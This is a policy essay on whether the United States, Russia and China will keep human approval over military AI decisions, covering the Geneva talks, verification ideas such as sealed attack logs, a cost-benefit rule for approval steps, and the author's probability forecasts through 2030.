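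Under the draft on the screen at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. That is accurate but makes the agreement sound stronger than it is, because it leaves open whether the regulations would be legally binding. CNA's report under the same headline (2026) attributes the weak text to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Either country can also block the next text, because the convention requires consensus.

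The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty would bind the countries that joined and could make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would do little about a race in decision speed if the countries in the race stayed out.

The US alternative is a voluntary 2023 declaration on responsible military AI. Its first draft included the pledge to keep humans in control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons use, but Kimball notes that the published version dropped it. The Irregular Warfare Center finds that the Trump administration hasn't withdrawn the declaration but seems to pay it little attention.

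### Why a gate is hard to inspect

Even governments that wanted to keep their gates would struggle to prove they had done so. Under New START, the treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces that expired in February 2026, each side could make 18 inspections a year. The inspections worked because missiles, silos and submarines take years to build and are hard to move or hide. An inspector's count of the warheads on a missile was probably still accurate a month later.

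A requirement for human approval is often a setting that the system's owner can change as soon as the inspector leaves. Inspectors making 18 visits a year at random times would average about half a visit per ten-day crisis, and a government in a crisis would probably refuse to let them in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons either.

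Reading the code more closely wouldn't solve this. A military won't show a rival the software its weapons use to recognize targets, because the rival could use it to hide from those weapons. And an approval step in the code can be meaningless in practice if a script approves everything automatically or a tired sergeant accepts every recommendation.

Perry World House thinks people often overstate the obstacles to agreements on AI. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that take years to settle. Much military AI also comes from private companies, whose testing standards are partly public and easier to cite in a treaty than those of a secret program. Both are good arguments for agreements about testing and training, but they help much less with the gate, since a force that has already absorbed the technology can change its setting in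 a minute.

Outsiders can still learn something by checking whether a force has what it needs to keep people involved. If a unit with three operators practices attacks with 300 drones that all strike within a minute, nobody is approving each shot, whatever its government claims. Having more operators doesn't prove the opposite, because a unit with 30 might not be using them to approve shots. But satellites and spies can watch exercises, and a country that wanted to reassure its rivals could invite observers.

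### Sealed logs

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check after an attack whether a human had approved it. In a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on robotic weapons, they suggested that states keep tamper-proof records of every attack. The weapon or its control station would record what the sensors showed, what the software recommended, who approved the attack and when. It would then compute a hash of the record, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and the state would deposit the hash with an international body.

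Nobody can read the record from its hash. But if the state later changed even one digit of the record, the new hash wouldn't match the old one. After a disputed attack, the state could show the relevant entry to investigators, who would know that it hadn't changed since the deposit.

A matching hash can't show that the record was accurate when it was made. A state could forge the approval in real time, or leave some weapons off the system. Investigators could look for odd patterns, such as an operator who approves every target in exactly a fifth of a second, but a programmer could add random delays. Opening a record might also reveal how good a sensor is, so governments would open as few as possible.

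Sealed logs would probably be most useful after an accident. Suppose a drone sinks a patrol boat and its owner blames a software error. Any aggressor would say the same, but a record sealed within minutes of the attack, showing that the drone classified the boat as an incoming missile, would give the other side a reason to believe the excuse and hold back, provided there is enough of a pause for someone to read it.

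Even an imperfect check can change what a cautious state does. Suppose it sees a 35% chance that its rival has removed the gate, which is over the 25% at which the state in the stag-hunt example delegated too. An inspection or a log audit catches a removed gate half the time and never accuses an innocent state. If the check finds nothing, the estimate falls to:

$$\frac{0.35 \times 0.5}{0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.65} \approx 0.21$$

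The state now keeps its own gate. If its suspicion had started at 60%, a clean result would have lowered it only to 43%, and the state would still have delegated. All these numbers are illustrative. Checks like this are therefore much more useful before suspicion has built up than during a crisis.

### Rules that radar can check

A more practical approach is to regulate machine behavior that other states can observe. In 1972, after years of collisions and near misses, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep clear of one another and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Neither side had to reveal anything about its weapons, because each could see the other's violations from its own ships.

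In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could cover how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet, and how governments tell each other about malfunctions. Countries wouldn't need to agree on what human control means to adopt it.

The distance between rival swarms would be the most useful thing to regulate. A drone that flies at 180 kilometers an hour covers two kilometers in 40 seconds. If two rivals kept their swarms 20 kilometers apart, the flight would take almost seven minutes, long enough for an officer to check whether an attack was real and perhaps to call someone. Both sides could monitor the gap with radar. Each could also keep requiring human approval at much lower risk, since waiting a minute for it would no longer mean losing the swarm.

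This wouldn't work against fast missiles, which can cross 20 kilometers in about 20 seconds. It would be hard to apply in a narrow strait, and harder still where two governments dispute who owns the water, because keeping away can look like giving up the claim. A state might also follow the rules for months as cover, then close the gap on the day it attacks. Even then, the movement would give its rival a few minutes' warning, which a software change would not.

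Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could carry reports of malfunctions. Past US-China channels have tended to close when relations got worse. The two countries have held talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement, but China cancelled a round in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. Chinese forces were holding large exercises around the island that week.

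## Which decisions states will keep slow

With no agreement to bind them, governments will mostly keep human approval where they think it is worth the delay. For a single alarm, a gate is worth keeping if

$$f \times g \times C \;>\; (1-f) \times r \times E$$

Here $f$ is the chance that the alarm is false, $g$ is the share of false alarms that the person at the gate catches, and $C$ is the loss from acting on a false alarm. The chance that the attack is real is $1-f$, the chance that waiting ruins the response is $r$, and the extra loss if it does is $E$. The left side is the average loss that the gate prevents, and the right side is the average loss that the delay causes.

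The figures below are invented to show how the rule works. Each case has its own scale of losses from 0 to 100, so losing a ship in one case and fighting a nuclear war in another can both count as 100.

| Alarm | Saved by the gate | Lost through delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning, secure forces | 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.2 |
| Nuclear warning, vulnerable forces | 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 |
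| Missile approaching a ship | 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 | 0.95 × 0.8 × 100 = 76 |

In both nuclear cases, leaders are in a bad crisis and think the alarm is probably real. A state with secure forces should still wait because it can retaliate later, but one that could lose most of its missiles has a reason to fire at once. On the ship, the alarm is almost certainly real, and a sailor with a few seconds would catch only half of the mistakes.

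Solving for $f$ gives the chance of a false alarm above which a gate is worth keeping:

$$f > \frac{rE}{gC + rE}$$

That is about 6% for the secure state, 47% for the vulnerable one and 89% for the ship. So even a state with vulnerable forces should keep its gate if it thinks an alarm is as likely to be false as real. In peacetime the gate is easy to justify because nearly every warning of a nuclear attack is false. The pressure to remove it comes in a crisis, when leaders start to believe the warnings.

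The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that, outside launch on warning, leaders may have days or weeks to make a nuclear decision. In those cases $r$ is close to zero and the gate has almost no disadvantage.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the chance of a real attack as fixed, but a rival's reaction to the gate may change it. If a vulnerable state removes its gate, as the table recommends, it can set off the cycle of mutual fear that Schelling described, making the next alarm more likely to be real. Each state could follow the rule correctly and still end up in a more dangerous crisis. Keeping a gate can also invite an attack if, for example, a rival knows that approval takes ten minutes and thinks it can finish the attack before then.

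$C$ also depends on which harms the decision-maker cares about. A commander who gives little weight to foreign civilians will assign a low $C$ to bombing the wrong building.

The gate's value also depends on the officers who staff it. If the secure state's officers come to trust the machine so much that they catch 10% of false alarms instead of 90%, the gate prevents a loss of only 3 and adds a loss of 4.2. The state would then be slightly better off without the gate, but much better off if its officers went back to catching most false alarms.

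Human approval can become a formality when there are too many decisions to review, even if the operators are diligent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping them. A 12-hour shift would leave 43 seconds for each. The center adds that Stanislav Petrov was lucky to have only one alarm to weigh in 1983, because a modern system might have given him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify Hamas targets in Gaza. The magazine reported that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

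### The gates leaders want

Leaders also want control for its own sake, which Horowitz argues many predictions of dangerous automation overlook. Leaders try not to limit their options in a crisis, and militaries prefer full control over their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction.

But a leader's wish for control doesn't protect every human check. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes what happens when machines replace the people between a commander and the weapons. Officers and soldiers normally obey, but they can question a strange order, carry it out slowly, or refuse one that is clearly unlawful. The US Air Force plans to have one crewed aircraft direct a handful of autonomous drones, which would remove the human wingmen who might have hesitated. If militaries keep replacing people at higher levels, a single hack, coup or faulty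 system could eventually redirect a decisive part of a force.

Torges looks to nuclear command for safeguards. Some verify that an order is genuine, and others limit how much of the force any one point can control. Leaders have good reason to want both, because these safeguards protect their authority from hackers and rebels. A third kind requires a second person to agree, or lets subordinates refuse. Leaders often resist this kind because it constrains them, and introducing it usually requires their consent.

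This suggests that leaders will keep the approval step they control themselves and care much less about keeping human approval further down the chain of command. A president who would never let a machine order a nuclear launch might readily accept one that carries out the order in place of crews who could refuse.

Horowitz thinks autocracies may accept more risk from AI in their nuclear systems than other states, partly because machines would leave fewer people who could disobey a launch order. AI could also protect the regime from its own conventional forces, since any pilot in an armed aircraft could turn against it, while a few loyal people at a central post could run a large robotic force. An autocrat may still dislike AI at first, because delegating to a machine looks like giving up power. Many autocrats also guard against coups by maintaining several rival military organizations, which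 conflicts with centralizing control. Horowitz notes that Leninist regimes such as China tend not to maintain rival forces, so they may find central control even more attractive.

The argument is plausible, but a leader who fears a coup should also fear a system that lets whoever seizes one control room command the whole force, which Torges calls the "insider threat". An autocrat might decide that a thousand unreliable officers, who would have to conspire with one another, are safer than five reliable ones. So regime type is a fairly weak reason to expect fewer gates below the leader in Russia and China, and almost no reason to expect either leader to give up the final decision.

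### How trust changes

Governments also have to estimate how often their machines are wrong, and Horowitz expects those estimates to go through three stages. The first is *automation bias*, when people trust a new technology more than it deserves. The second is a *trust gap*, when the technology has improved but accidents or disappointments have made people trust it too little. With enough experience, they reach *calibration*, when their trust roughly matches how well the technology works.

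His example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technology when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably hurt the army's performance. More recent surveys suggested that soldiers calling for air support preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone even when the two had identical capabilities.

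In the first stage, leaders underestimate $f$ while operators stop looking for errors, so $g$ falls. Governments remove gates too early, and the gates they keep work badly. In the second stage, leaders overestimate $f$ and keep gates that do more harm than good. They may also reject software that would have exposed a false warning. Horowitz says a small trust gap could still help guard against automation bias in detecting missile attacks.

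Different decisions will probably go through these stages at different speeds. An army that uses thousands of drones quickly learns how often they hit the wrong target. A nuclear warning program would have to train on simulated attacks, since there is no large collection of real ones, and nobody would know its true error rate. That should keep nuclear officers cautious for a long time. Intelligence work seems closer to the first stage, judging by the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo.

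Horowitz offers the stages as a way of thinking about trust, not as a timetable. He acknowledges that some technologies skip the early hype and that an accident can send a military back to an earlier stage.

### Six forecasts

Each probability below is the author's judgment of the chance that the United States, Russia and China will *all* keep a working human gate through the end of 2030. A gate works if a person must approve each act and has enough time and information to refuse. The figures are lower than they would be for any single country because a forecast fails if even one of the three doesn't keep its gate. If each country had a 90% chance of keeping its gate, and the chances were independent, the chance that all three would do so would be only 73%.

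| Decision | Chance that all three keep a working gate | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | 95% | Down: evidence of a test in which a machine gives the launch order |
| Nuclear warning | 75% | Down: a command cuts the officers who check warnings, or runs all its sensors through one program |
| Target selection | 50% | Down: strikes per day rise much faster than the number of reviewers |
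| Drone strikes under jamming | 10% | Up: armies order drones that abort when they lose their link |
| Missile defense at close range | 5% | Up: navies keep their guns out of automatic mode in a war zone |
| Cyber defense | 5% | Up: a government requires approval for each block after a costly automated shutdown |

**Nuclear launch.** All three countries have forces that could survive an attack, and their leaders want to make this decision themselves. Even Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that automated threats can work, think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. They describe three situations that could tempt a leader to do it: fear that an attack will kill the leadership, fear of losing a conventional war very quickly, and a war that is already going badly. Russia is the most likely of the three countries to end up in one of these situations, and accounts for most of the remaining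 5%. The estimate would be lower if it included North Korea.

A government's announcement that it had automated its launch system would be much weaker evidence than a test, since a bluff offers some of the benefit of a real system without the danger of an accidental launch. It seems considerably more likely that a leader will claim by 2030 to have such a system than that a major power will switch one on by then.

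**Nuclear warning.** The check that officers provide on nuclear warnings could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Horowitz warns that a country that trusts its warning algorithms completely may reduce the number of watch officers or cut them out. It could also keep the officers at their desks while they gradually stop questioning the screen. The integration of AI into nuclear systems has begun without the safety frameworks it needs, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. The group wants every nuclear state to review its systems for such failures. The estimate is still fairly high because mistakes would be catastrophic and nuclear officers have good reasons to distrust a program that has never been tested in a real attack.

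**Target selection.** All three militaries will almost certainly keep a formal approval step for targets that planners choose in advance, such as bridges and command posts, because waiting rarely ruins an attack on a bridge. It is less certain whether the approvers will have time to find mistakes or will know where the information came from. The security scholar Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention how uncertain their data are. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see the source.

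A large war would make this worse, because the number of targets would jump. In a study by the Open Nuclear Network (2024), the median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030. Suppose the three militaries have a 60% chance of keeping working gates without such a war and 20% with one. The overall chance is then

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

The 60% and 20% are guesses, based on the view that militaries can afford good review in peacetime, since it mostly takes more staff, but that few will pay for it until a scandal forces them to.

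**Drone strikes under jamming.** When the radio link fails, waiting for approval means not attacking at all, so $r$ is 1. Suppose the drone has a 20% chance of having picked the wrong target, and an operator would catch 70% of those mistakes. If a mistake counts as a loss of 30 and a missed enemy vehicle as a loss of 10, the gate prevents an average loss of 4.2 but causes one of 8, so an army fighting along a front with no civilians will want to remove it. If civilians are nearby and a mistake counts as a loss of 100, the gate prevents an average loss of 14 and is worth keeping. Some armies may therefore let drones choose targets near the front but not in towns, if they trust the drones to stay within that boundary.

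An operator who picks a target vehicle before the link fails has still approved the attack, so this would count as a working human-approval gate. But Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose its own target after losing contact, so this forecast may already have failed. Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to invest in millions of drones that will be hard to manage without autonomy, and consider the risks of that autonomy much smaller than those of automating nuclear launch.

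ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) gives the best reason to hesitate, which is that autonomy is most useful when communications fail, just when current AI is most dangerous and no person can step in. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal attacks. The first clear sign of American practice may come from the planned Autonomous Warfare Command's rules for drones that lose contact.

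Crews can already let close-range missile defense guns such as Phalanx fire without approving each shot, and they do so for the reason shown in the ship example. Faster missiles will give them more reason to allow this.

Crews have more reason to wait before shooting at an aircraft than at a missile. Suppose a radar track might be an airliner, so that shooting it down by mistake would do 100 units of harm, and waiting would let the crew catch half of its mistakes. Because an aircraft is slower than a missile, waiting ruins the defense only 10% of the time. The crew should then wait whenever it sees more than about a 17% chance that the track is innocent, compared with 89% for the incoming missile. Navies and air-defense units will probably keep human approval for shooting at aircraft. Requiring approval helps only if the software can tell an aircraft from a missile, which the Patriots in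 Iraq failed to do.

**Cyber defense** means blocking traffic or isolating an infected computer on a military's own network. A mistake usually does little harm because staff can reconnect the computer, while an attacker's software can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the alert. In 2016, Robert Work named cyber warfare as an area where the United States would delegate to machines. The Pentagon is moving slowly on AI in nuclear command, but Scharre and Depp report that it is bringing AI into cybersecurity even there.

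Automatically cutting off a suspicious office computer is a nuisance, but cutting off a missile-warning site in a crisis could look like the start of an attack. Governments should require human approval before cutting off such a site. They are also much more likely to keep a person in charge of attacks on foreign networks (perhaps 70% for all three countries), because such attacks can start a war and are harder to undo.

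### What other forecasters asked

The closest published forecasts cover whether states will put AI into nuclear command, not whether they will remove people from it. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports estimates from professional forecasters at the forecasting platform Metaculus. They gave the United States a 20% chance of integrating a neural network into its nuclear command systems by 2028, and China a 15% chance. To count, the network had to be essential to a task such as choosing targets, planning a missile's path or cleaning up a signal, though older systems could still check its work.

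These figures are low partly because the integration also had to become public by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of integrating AI and a 35% chance of this becoming public if it did, or 21% overall. The same forecaster's figures for China were 70% and 15%, or about 11% overall. The forecasters as a group thought China was more likely to integrate AI, but gave it the lower figure because China is better at keeping secrets.

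Their estimates are compatible with a 95% chance that people keep the launch decision, because even a neural network that removes noise from a radar signal would count as integration. Such a network leaves the launch decision to people and might even give the president more time. It matters more for the warning forecast, because an officer who sees only the cleaned-up signal may be unable to notice the program's errors.

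Secrecy also makes the six forecasts hard to check. Outsiders may not know whether a military's approval step still works, so some of the forecasts could fail years before anyone finds out.

### Restraint without a treaty

All six estimates concern what governments will choose to do. The prospects for binding commitments are far worse. The author puts the chance that the United States, Russia and China are all parties to a binding ban on automated nuclear launch by the end of 2030 at about 7%. The chance for a binding rule requiring human approval of conventional attacks is closer to 2%. Existing pledges show that the countries can agree on a principle, but inspectors would struggle to verify the details, and the talks in Geneva showed how little the United States and Russia want a treaty on conventional weapons.

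Schwartz and Horowitz support a binding nuclear ban anyway. They admit that verifying it might be impossible, but think a country that had made a formal public promise would face worse consequences for cheating, especially if it had also written the promise into domestic law. States could threaten sanctions against anyone they caught building an automated launch system. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) points out that countries face no penalty for ignoring voluntary principles.

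Horowitz notes that the states least sure of their ability to retaliate may also be the least willing to accept limits on automatic retaliation, because it is worth the most to them. A ban would be easiest to get from governments that would have required human approval anyway.

A treaty could still matter to a government that would gain only a little by removing the gate. In the example with vulnerable forces, removing the gate gains the state 29 points, so a 10-point penalty for breaking the treaty wouldn't stop it. If the state's forces were slightly safer and it stood to gain only 5 points, the same penalty would be enough.
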